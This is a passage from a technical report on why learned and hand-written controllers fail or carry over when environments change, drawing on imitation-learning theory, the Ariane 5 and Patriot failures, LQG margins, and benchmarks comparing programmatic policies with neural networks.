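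Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the copy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

T²·ε

The reason is that a mistake can occur at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the copy never recovers, so every remaining step also goes wrong. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10, out of a maximum possible cost of 100.

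The remedy is to train the controller on the states it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced a method of doing this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learned controller runs, an expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the computer adds these examples to the data and retrains the controller. After several rounds, the data include the controller's own mistakes and how to recover from them. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

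The extra cost is then at most u·T·ε, where u is the most a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a step or so, u is about 1 and the bound for the same numbers is about 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. In the first bound, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, while in the second it is the rate on the learner's own states, where 0.001 may be harder to achieve.

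*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can avoid the growth with T² under three assumptions: the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the network can represent the expert's rule, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. With enough recordings, the copy is then unlikely to depart from the expert at any point in a run, however long the run. The reward it loses relative to the expert grows in proportion to T, even though nobody corrects the learner. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the fraction of the available reward that was lost. The paper also showed that growth with T² can be unavoidable when the expert sometimes acts at random.

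Imitation errors can be much worse when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The small system from the first section gives an idea of how a copy can be unstable when the expert is not. Suppose the expert holds the error x at exactly 0. The recordings then contain only x = 0 and u = 0, and the rule u = −k·x fits them for every k. If training happens to return k = 2.25 and b is 1, each step multiplies the error by −1.25, and a disturbance of 0.001 grows to about 0.8 within 30 steps.

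Here the error compounds because the data do not determine k, so more varied data should help. If someone pushes the system off course while the expert is in control, the recordings show how hard the expert pushes back, which determines k. The *Pitfalls* paper reports preliminary evidence that expert data covering a wide range of states prevent the error from compounding, even in unstable systems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends such data, along with having the network commit to several actions at a time.

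Compounding error may partly explain why the robot models in the previous section often failed when the arm started in a different pose. Those models learn largely from demonstrations, and a new pose puts them outside the demonstrated states from the first step. Compounding error is less of a problem for reinforcement learning in the original environment, because the controller is trained on states that it reaches itself. This training helps less when a change in the environment leads to states that the controller never reached in training.

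### Not knowing which environment this is

Even when a controller has learned everything it can from the training data, how a new environment works may remain uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty changes the kind of problem the controller has to solve.

Suppose a robot has learned, for every door in its training building, whether to push or pull. It then comes to a door in a new building where, based on its training, there is a 60% chance that pushing is right. A controller that always takes its best guess will push every time, so it has a 40% chance of never getting through. A controller that pushes once and then pulls needs 0.6·1 + 0.4·2 = 1.4 tries on average. Even a controller without memory does better than the first if it chooses at random, and needs just under two tries on average if it pushes 55% of the time.

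None of this is useful in the training building, where the camera shows which door it is and each door has one right action. More generally, a single known environment with a fully visible state always has a best policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. Training therefore favours a fixed action for each observation. In a new building the camera image is just as clear, but how the door works is now a hidden part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the controller sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the controller's limited knowledge.

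One demonstration of the effect used a game in which the controller sees a picture and guesses what it shows, losing a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. Controllers trained in the usual way tended to repeat the same wrong guess on unfamiliar pictures, even though a process of elimination would have worked much better.

This argument is a reason for controllers to adjust themselves. The controller that estimated b from its first step and then corrected k was solving a hidden-state problem of this kind. The argument matters less when one cautious action works in every likely environment, or when experimenting is dangerous. It also applies to hand-written code, since a programmer who has only seen doors that open inwards may write a rule that pushes forever.

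### Can training find a solution that does carry over?

None of these mechanisms makes transfer impossible. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system that makes good decisions under many different distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of how variables influence each other and with what probabilities. In Pong, while the ball is travelling towards the learned player, the opponent's paddle responds to the ball but doesn't affect it. A system with that model can work out that freezing the opponent won't change where the ball arrives.

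The proof shows how to recover the model from the system's decisions. Suppose a system has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it earns 1 point if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home earns nothing. An observer wants to know what probability of rain, p, the system has learned. The observer offers it a mixture of two situations, with ordinary weather in a fraction q of cases and guaranteed dry weather in the rest. Taking the umbrella is worthwhile once

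q·(2p − 1) > 1 − q

which is the same as q > 1/(2p). If the system starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. By repeating this with shifts in other variables, the observer can reconstruct the probabilities and the direction of each influence.

The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet its assumptions, which are demanding:

- The system decides optimally under a large family of shifts, including random mixtures of them. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate.
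- The system is told which shift has occurred, so it doesn't face the uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues describe.
- The best decision differs between shifts. Otherwise one fixed rule would do everywhere, and watching it would reveal nothing.
- The decision affects the reward but none of the other variables that the reward depends on. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

The last assumption excludes most of the controllers in this report, because their actions affect their later inputs. Steering a car, for example, changes where the car is. The theorem therefore covers a simpler kind of problem and only suggests what might happen in closed loops.

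Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to both trained and programmed systems. They also proved a converse, that a system with the right causal model can work out good decisions under all these shifts. A learned system with such a model could therefore cope with them as well as a hand-written one. But data from a single unchanging environment often isn't enough for training to produce the model, as with the ball and the opponent in Pong. A controller that only has to handle a few changes can also manage with much less than such a model. SCoBots, for example, had no explicit model of the game, but they coped with an invisible opponent once the opponent was left out of their inputs.

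A high score is weak evidence that a controller has a good model of the game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five systems that learn to predict the game and use the predictions to train their controllers. The controllers played Pong well, but the learned models did poorly when the researchers froze them and tested them separately. The same gap was common across a standard set of 26 Atari games.

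## What lets hand-written code carry over, and when does it fail?

When several rules fit the training data, a programmer can choose the one that will still work after the environment changes if she knows something the data don't contain, such as that a Pong paddle has to meet the ball whatever the opponent does. She can put this knowledge into code in several ways. A few help the code work unchanged in a new environment, but most only make it easier to repair.

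### What code can carry

Code is easier to reuse unchanged when its procedure is correct for inputs of any size. Suppose the planner for a delivery van follows the rule "drive to the nearest address not yet visited, and repeat until none is left". Each pass removes one address from the list, so we know without testing that the van will visit them all, whether there are five or fifty. This proof doesn't cover the length of the route, which may be needlessly long. A planner that compares every possible order would find the shortest route, but five addresses have 120 orders and fifty have about 3 × 10⁶⁴, too many to compare in any practical time. Some neural networks also accept inputs of any length, but good scores on short inputs don't prove that they will work on long ones.

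Naming a quantity in code mostly makes the code easier to repair. A wheeled robot can calculate how far it has gone by multiplying the number of wheel turns by 2πr, where r is the wheel's radius. If the code sets wheel_radius to 0.10 metres and somebody fits wheels with a radius of 0.12 metres, the code underestimates every distance by a sixth until that number is edited. The name doesn't help the code work unedited unless the program also measures the quantity, as the self-adjusting controller in the first section did with b. A neural policy trained on the old wheels also depends on their radius, but usually no single weight stores it.

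The quantity does need a name. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, relates how the developers of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter explained its loss in 1999. They had reused ground software from an earlier Mars mission and had to replace one equation, because the new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size. The old equation included the factor 4.45, which converts pounds of force to newtons, but the number was buried in the formula with no obvious comment. The supplier's new equation used English units, and the team inserted it without the factor. The spacecraft then entered the Martian atmosphere too low. (Accounts differ on whether anybody had specified the units.)

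Model predictive control (MPC) keeps quantities such as mass together in its model, so an engineer who fits a heavier arm to a robot can repair the controller by entering the new mass or replacing the whole model, without changing the optimiser.

Dividing a program into modules also makes it easier to repair. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that programmers list the design decisions most likely to change and hide each one in its own module. In one of his examples, a program makes an index from lines of text. If every module reads the lines directly from memory, changing how they are stored means editing every module, whereas only one module has to change if the others request the lines from it. This only helps with changes the designer foresaw. Modules also make it tempting to reuse a part in another system without checking the conditions under which it used to work.

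Comments and specifications can help people decide whether to reuse code, but they have no effect on a running program, so they can't help code carry over unless somebody edits it. An assertion records a condition in the code, such as an upper limit on speed, that the program checks as it runs. If the check fails, the system can switch to a fallback, provided that somebody has written one that works.

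### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The official inquiry board traced the accident to software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a sensor unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. The controller was in the main computer, which used these measurements to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, so one could take over if the other failed.

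Before lift-off, the unit has to establish which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, requires the rocket to stand still. On Ariane 4, the unit entered flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown, but the alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after that. This let the launch team restart a countdown that stopped in those last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They did this once, in 1989.

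Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that worked. As a result, the function ran for about 40 seconds into the flight, when its results were meaningless.

One of those results, the horizontal bias, is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The code converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed within that limit for as long as the function ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded the limit.

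In an earlier analysis, the engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail, and they had protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They had reasoned that these three values were either physically limited or far from the limit. The Board found no reference to this reasoning in the source code, and no evidence that anybody had checked it against trajectory data. *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) reports that the 16-bit limit did appear in an obscure part of a document.

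SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* gives the chain of events that followed, which took only about two seconds:

1. The conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way.
3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data.
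4. The main computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Aerodynamic forces tore off the boosters, and this triggered the self-destruct system.

Shutting down a faulty processor makes sense when the fault is a random hardware failure, because the backup is probably healthy. Here both units ran the same code on the same flight, so the backup gave no protection. The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. The overflow occurred in a calculation that no longer served any purpose, and it destroyed the rocket only because the units shut down.

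The tests missed the problem because they left out the new trajectory. The project partners had agreed not to put the Ariane 5 trajectory into the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The project also ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, but it had decided in 1992 to use software stand-ins for the real inertial units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the failure. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

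The Ariane 4 flights never pushed the horizontal bias past its limit, so adding the missing protection would not have made the code perform better on those flights. Similarly, a learned controller gains nothing in training from being able to handle changes in a quantity that never varies. But people had once reasoned about the Ariane limit, and investigators could follow their reasoning. The Board started work on 13 June and had its report ready on 19 July.

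The inquiry board's first recommendation was to switch off alignment after lift-off. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's response, added that the units would no longer shut down their processors after a fault and that engineers would test them on real trajectories. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also lists identifying every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives. People made all of these repairs, and none of the code had adapted to the new rocket.

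### Was the software at fault?

The Board blamed specification and design errors in the software for the loss, which Le Lann (1996) put at 1.9 billion francs (about $370 million) and a year's delay. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, he instead blamed system engineering, the work of establishing what the whole rocket requires and sizing its parts accordingly. The range of the horizontal bias depends on how fast the rocket moves sideways, which is a question of physics, so the programmers couldn't determine it by themselves. Someone responsible for the whole system had to give it to them.

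He supports this with a thought experiment. If engineers had built the same conversion into a chip, with the same 16 bits for the result, the flight would have failed in the same way. It would also have failed if they had proved every module correct against its specification. This is convincing, because such a proof only shows that a module meets its specification, and here the specification left out the new rocket's trajectory. But it doesn't excuse leaving the limit out of the source code. A reader who found it there could have asked whether the new trajectory would exceed it.

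Jézéquel and Meyer draw that lesson, arguing that "reuse without a contract is sheer folly". A contract here is a precise statement, in the code, of what a module needs from its inputs and what it delivers in return. Checking the contract only in flight might not have saved the rocket, because the overflow did raise an error, and the response to that error caused the damage. The contract would have helped if someone had compared it with the new trajectory before launch or run a test that violated it.

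Peter Ladkin reached a similar position in a comparison of these arguments published by the University of Bielefeld (1998). He classified the accident as a requirements error but still wanted programmers to write down such ranges so that safety reviewers would see them. He admitted that reviewers might skim over them. Nuseibeh (1997) argues in *Ariane 5* that leaving the variable unprotected was the right decision when the engineers made it and became wrong when the requirements changed.

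Leveson goes further and argues that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. She recommends a fresh safety analysis for every reuse, and a complete rewrite if the analysis would cost too much. She also defends engineers' reluctance to touch working code, since people often introduce errors when they change software they didn't write. For example, the Mars Climate Orbiter team edited the old code for the new spacecraft, and the edit removed the conversion factor.

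### A repair that arrived a day late

Finding and fixing the assumption quickly may not be enough. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a system designed to operate in Europe for a few hours at a time, against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. In the Gulf War, the US Army ran it for days in fixed positions against Scud missiles, which fly at about Mach 5.

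The Patriot missile system's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to a real number with 24 bits of precision, which lost about a ten-millionth of a second per count. After an hour, the radar's search area for a Scud was off by 7 metres, which did no harm. The error grew to 55 metres after 8 hours and 137 metres after about 20 hours, when the target fell outside the search area. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours, and its error had reached 687 metres. It didn't engage an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers.

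The Army received Israeli data about the drift on 11 February and released corrected software five days later. The software took another ten days to reach Dhahran, arriving on 26 February, because transport was slow to arrange in a war zone. A restart of 60 to 90 seconds would also have reset the clock, but the Army warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. Officials had assumed that nobody ran the system for that long.

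This case also shows how readily programmers can repair hand-written code. They modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict as they learned more about Scuds.

### An optimal design with almost no safety margin

The programmers of Ariane and Patriot had overlooked something, which might be less likely when engineers derive a controller mathematically. A standard method is LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) design. The engineer writes down a linear model of the system with random noise, and a cost that grows with the square of the errors and of the actions, then derives the controller with the lowest expected cost. This controller consists of a Kalman filter, which estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and a feedback law, which multiplies the estimate by fixed gains.

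The gain margin, a measure of such a controller's robustness, is the range of factors by which the strength of the system's response can change before the closed loop becomes unstable. In the small system from the first section, with k = 0.9, the response b could rise from 1 to about 2.2. Control theorists knew that the optimal feedback law tolerates at least a halving or a doubling of the response if it can measure the whole state. In 1978 John Doyle showed that there is no such guarantee when the controller has to rely on a Kalman filter.

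His counterexample has two state variables, one sensor and one action. Let m be the true strength of the response divided by its strength in the model, so that m = 1 if the model is right. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(f·d)

where f is the size of the gains in the feedback law and d is the size of the gains in the filter. They depend on two numbers that the designer chooses, the weight q on errors and the assumed strength σ of the disturbances:

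f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

With q = σ = 1, both gains are about 4.24 and the limit on m is 1.056. With q = σ = 10,000, both gains are about 102 and the limit is 1.0001, so a motor 0.01% stronger than its model would make the system unstable. Larger values of q and σ reduce the margin further. The filter predicts the effect of each action from the modelled response, so its state estimate is wrong when the true response differs, and high gains amplify the error. Designers had often raised q and σ because they believed this would make the system less sensitive.

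*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) analyzes a digital-controller version of the example and finds that m must stay between about 0.98 and 1.0007. The uncontrolled system in the example is unstable, but the paper notes that LQG controllers can have poor margins for stable systems too.

The result means that an LQG controller can be fragile, so engineers have to check each one. They have since developed design methods that restore the margin or account for a stated amount of model error.

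LQG fails here for much the same reason as training does. The cost measures performance only at m = 1, so it does not reflect what happens even at m = 1.001. Reinforcement learning that fully solved the same problem, with the same model and cost, would produce an equally fragile controller. But with LQG, the engineer can calculate the margin from the equations before anybody switches the machine on, whereas with a large neural policy she would normally have to estimate it by running tests.

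### Is code cheaper to repair than a network?

Hand-written code adapts by itself only where somebody has programmed it to, as in adaptive control. A weaker claim is that people can repair code with little work because they can read it and find the assumption that no longer holds. Evidence for this claim should measure the hours that repairs take.

There is very little evidence of that kind. The most direct comparison again comes from Pong. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extracted short Python programs from trained controllers. One of the six conditions in the Pong program used the opponent's height. When the researchers replaced it with the ball's height, the program kept its score against an opponent that stood still and lost nothing in the original game. Delfosse and colleagues had got a similar result by retraining their controllers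 with the opponent hidden. Editing one name is less work than retraining, but the researchers already knew which object caused the trouble, and the comparison leaves out the time it took to discover this.

Other studies suggest that small edits can have large effects when people can read the controller. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) reports that non-experts made mediocre programs perform much better with slight changes. In *Neural DNF-MT* (2025), the controller is a neural network that researchers can translate into logical rules. When they changed how the goal worked in a corridor of doors, they edited the rules by hand and could then translate them back into the network. Readability therefore depends on the controller's form rather than on whether a person wrote it.

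People who build video games often claim the opposite, that hand-written code takes more work to maintain. Studios use scripted bots to test their games. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that almost any update to a game is likely to require rewriting the scripts, while a learned bot can be retrained with little or no change to the set-up. *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (2022) adds that a design change can make scripted bots unusable, and that imitation learning can train a replacement in minutes or a few hours.

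These papers promote learned bots and offer their claims about repair as reasons to try the method, without measuring labour. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) also praises easy retraining, but recommends using learned bots alongside scripts, not in place of them. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists short training time as a requirement for game developers, because a game in development can change every day.

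Both sides may be right about different repairs. Somebody who repairs code has to find the broken assumption, change it and check the result. Retraining can skip the first step, because it works without identifying the broken assumption, but it needs a simulator or fresh data that reflect the change, and a reward that still describes the task. For a game studio this is easy, because the updated game is itself the simulator. The Ariane engineers would have had to simulate the new trajectory, and that simulation would also have exposed the fault in the old code.

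Checking a repaired controller can take far more work than the edit itself, whether the controller is learned or hand-written. Switching off one function after lift-off is a small change, but ESA also committed to re-examining all the software on board, and the programme was delayed by a year.

A proper test would expose both kinds of controller to the same change and record the hours, data and computing time each needed to work again. Researchers have not yet made even the simpler comparison of how much effort each kind takes to build for the same tasks, at least when an AI system writes the programs. *EliteTable* (2026), which improves controllers by repeatedly revising their source code, notes that matched comparisons with training neural policies are still needed. The labour involved is also changing, because researchers now ask AI systems to revise a controller for a new environment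 just by reading the code, as in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

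## Does a learned solution carry over better when it is a program?

Hand-written code differs from a neural policy in two ways: a person wrote it, and it is a program instead of a set of weights. Comparing them directly doesn't show which difference matters. Programmatic policies help separate the two differences because they are programs that a computer finds by search, much as it finds a network's weights by training.

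Between 2018 and 2021, several papers reported that such programs carried over to new environments much better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, returned to three of the test problems and changed how they trained the networks. Most of the programs' lead disappeared. They argue that these problems don't show what programs are good for because the problems are too easy for networks.

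### How a computer finds a program

A computer can train a network in small steps because a slight change in the weights usually changes the reward only slightly. But a small change to a program, such as swapping a "less than" for a "greater than", can make a good controller useless, and most random programs are useless to begin with. Every method for learning programs therefore needs a way to narrow the search.

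Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the search by imitation. Their method, NDPS (neurally directed program search), produces drivers for TORCS, a car-racing simulator where the controller reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration. A network first learns to drive by reinforcement learning, and the computer then searches for a program that takes the same actions. The researchers supply a sketch, an outline with blanks that allows only programs that switch between feedback rules. The computer fills in the conditions for switching and the numbers in each rule. As in DAgger, the program also drives laps, and the computer adds the situations that come up, with the network's actions in them, to the examples the program should imitate. Without that step, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program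 that could finish the race.

This is one of the programs NDPS found for the accelerator, rewritten to be easier to read:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
error = target - rpm
acceleration = 3.97 * error
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The program adjusts acceleration to keep the engine speed (rpm, on a scale from 0 to 1) near a target, which is slightly higher when the car is almost exactly on the centre line. The first term increases as the engine speed falls further below the target, the second corrects errors that persist, and the third reduces acceleration when the engine is already speeding up. With a steady reading of 0.40 on the centre line, the terms add up to about 0.16, so the car accelerates gently. If the reading had just risen from 0.39, the third term would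 contribute −0.49 and outweigh the other two. Engineers call this a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms.

The program uses only 2 of the 29 sensors and has no direct information about the next bend. The "if" hardly matters on the easier track, where programs without branches lapped in 61.60 seconds, compared with 61.56 for the full method. People had supplied most of the program's structure through the sketch, and when the researchers removed the sketch, the search found no program that could finish the race.

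Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL, which goes back and forth between the two forms. It starts with a simple program and adds a small correction from a network:

action = program(s) + λ·network(s)

where s is the state and λ is a small constant. Reinforcement learning improves the correction while the program stays fixed. The computer then searches for a new program that imitates the sum, and the next round starts from there.

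LEAPS, the method in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, finds programs without needing a network to imitate. It generates 50,000 random programs and uses most of them to train a network that turns a program into a list of numbers and back, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar lists. To solve a task, LEAPS tries a batch of lists, runs the programs they stand for, and picks the next batch from near the best ones. The programs control Karel, a simulated robot that can move around a grid, turn, and pick up or put down markers. They can test whether the way is clear ahead, to the left or to the right, and whether Karel's cell has a marker.

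*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) introduces programmatic state machines (PSMs). A state machine is a program with a few modes, each with its own action and conditions for switching to another mode. In one example, the program gets a car out of a tight parking space. The car drives forward and to the left until it is about 0.3 metres from the car in front, then backward and to the right until it is about as close to the car behind, and repeats this until it has room to leave. A last mode straightens the car. The same rules work in a tighter space, where the car repeats these moves more times.

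To find such a machine, the computer first works out a good fixed sequence of movements for each of several starting positions, favouring sequences that resemble what the current state machine would do. It then fits a new state machine to these sequences and repeats both steps.

### Racing and the reward for speed

The NDPS programs were slower than the networks on the training tracks, but they finished every race on four unfamiliar tracks of similar difficulty. The networks all crashed on those tracks, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres on average.

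Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs survived because they drove slowly. The reward for the networks at each step was

β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and the new ones used β = 0.5. Every term contains V, so for a car moving forward the reward equals

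V·(β·cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

and extra speed pays only if the bracket is positive. Suppose the car points straight along the track and d = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the edge. With β = 1 the bracket is 0.4, so going faster earns more. With β = 0.5 it is −0.1, so going faster costs reward. The change therefore does more than make speed less valuable, since in some positions it turns a reason to accelerate into a reason to brake.

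The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. For the cautious networks (β = 0.5), it also gives the share that finished each new track.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
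| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The cautious networks that carried over were slower than the original networks on both training tracks. But they had better lap times than the programs on Aalborg and the two tracks paired with it.

The percentages leave out the runs in which training failed. Only 13 of 30 runs on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg produced a network that could complete laps of its own training track. A developer would notice the failures and discard them before trying a new track, so they mainly waste computing time. Because of them, though, the two scores of 100% are based on only four networks. The results for the programs and the original networks come from the 2018 paper, with three models each, so training may have differed in more than the reward.

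Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that the programs would crash on new tracks if the search had found faster ones. They didn't test this, but some results for PROPEL fit the conjecture. Verma and colleagues trained controllers on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, with 25 runs for each training track. PROPEL's programs finished in at least half the runs for 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track. PROPEL can also produce decision trees, which were faster than the programs on all five training tracks but finished in at least half the runs for only 5 of the 20 combinations. The trees differ from the programs in more than speed, so this is at most weak evidence for the conjecture.

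Networks succeeded in 2 of the 20 combinations, but eight of the 20 are a poor test of whether a solution carries over, because most networks trained on two of the five tracks hadn't learned to finish the track they trained on. In the other 12, the programs succeeded in five and the networks in two, so the programs still lead, but by less than in the full table.

In the PROPEL paper, the most reliable controller was the hand-written PID program that PROPEL started from. It never crashed on any of the five tracks, but it took 313 seconds to lap G-Track, compared with 94 for PROPEL's program and 79 for the network. If the only aim is to get round an unfamiliar track, it is hard to do better than a slow, simple rule.

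Speed may not explain another of the original results. In the 2018 paper, Verma and colleagues made the engine-speed and track-position sensors cut out at random half the time. On the easier training track, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976. Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat this test with cautious networks.

Programs were also easier to verify. For the accelerator program above, Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over six steps, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The proof depends only on the program, so it holds on every track, whereas a test lap gives evidence about only one. Their network was too large for the verification tools of the time. However, the proof guarantees only smooth acceleration, which does not rule out a crash.

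### Grid worlds and what the controller sees

LEAPS found its programs on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells, and the researchers then ran them on grids of 100×100. In two tasks, climbing a staircase and getting through a maze, the programs kept their full scores. A recurrent network, which updates a memory at each step, got the same information about nearby cells as the programs but scored 0.00 and 0.04 on the large grids.

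A network that saw the whole grid scored zero on both because it failed to learn the tasks, not because a learned solution failed to carry over. Its input changes size with the grid, so the researchers had to train a new network on the large grids.

Rajabpour and colleagues tried a simpler network with no memory of its own, which received its last action along with the information about nearby cells. The last action matters because Karel can see exactly the same surroundings going up a staircase as going down, and a controller with no record of the past can't tell the two apart. A recurrent network could learn to keep such a record, but it is harder to train.

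The table gives average scores on the small grids and then on the 100×100 grids, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | LEAPS program | Recurrent network | Simple network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber: climb to a marker | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze: find the way to a marker | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff: add markers where there are some already | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
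| FourCorner: visit all four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester: collect a marker from every cell | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

On all five tasks, the simple network did at least as well as the programs on both sizes of grid, and on four tasks it kept a perfect score. A controller that sees only the neighbouring cells can learn to follow the wall on its right, and a larger maze doesn't change what it sees at each step. A network that sees the whole grid can instead learn rules that depend on where things are on a small grid. Hiding the opponent in Pong likewise removed a shortcut by restricting the inputs.

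The programs had this advantage from the start because the people who designed their language chose not to include the rest of the grid in its inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues could make the same choice for a network.

But the inputs can't fully explain the difference, because the recurrent network had the same view of nearby cells and still did badly. The simpler design and the last action must have helped, and the training set-up may have too. For three of the tasks, Rajabpour and colleagues trained on every combination of starting positions for Karel and the goal. They also tried many training settings before choosing one.

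Narrow inputs also have a disadvantage. In Harvester, the network that saw the whole grid scored 0.90 on the small grid, well ahead of everything in the table, probably because it could see which markers were left. None of the controllers could do the task at 100×100. The new tests' limit of 10,000 steps would have kept even a perfect controller to about half the maximum score, since each of the nearly 10,000 markers takes a move and a pick-up, but 0.04 is far below that.

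### Parking and the form of the solution

In the parking task, the distance between the two parked cars was 12 to 13.5 metres in training and 11 to 12 metres in testing. Inala and colleagues reported that their state machine got out of the tighter spaces every time, while networks that had done almost perfectly in training did poorly. In four of the eight tasks, the networks also worked under the changed conditions. The researchers trained five controllers with each method and reported results for the one that did best in training.

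Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks and tested each from 100 starting positions. At the training distances, the state machines succeeded in 26% of attempts on average and the networks in 86%. At the tighter distances, both did poorly on average, with the state machines succeeding in 16% of attempts and the networks in 18%.

The result is different for the controllers that did best in training. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 training positions, and both also solved all 100 of the harder test positions. Six of the 15 networks solved every training position, but none of them solved every test position. So selecting controllers with a perfect training record would have found two state machines that also solved every harder position, but no such network. Two successes are not many, but this is the clearest sign in these experiments that the program form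 itself can help. The likely reason is that the state machines drive forward and back in a loop, which works for any number of repeats.

The same form made a good solution hard to find, and 28 of the 30 searches failed. At that rate, five runs would produce a fully reliable solution only about 29% of the time. The earlier result may therefore be partly due to luck, unless the two set-ups differed in some important way.

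A later version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026), gives two conditions for a solution to carry over to a new environment ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or outside the training conditions). The programming language or network must be able to express a solution that works there, and the search must be able to find it. According to the paper, the languages in the earlier studies could express roughly the same solutions as networks, so changing the networks' training was enough to find ones that carried over.

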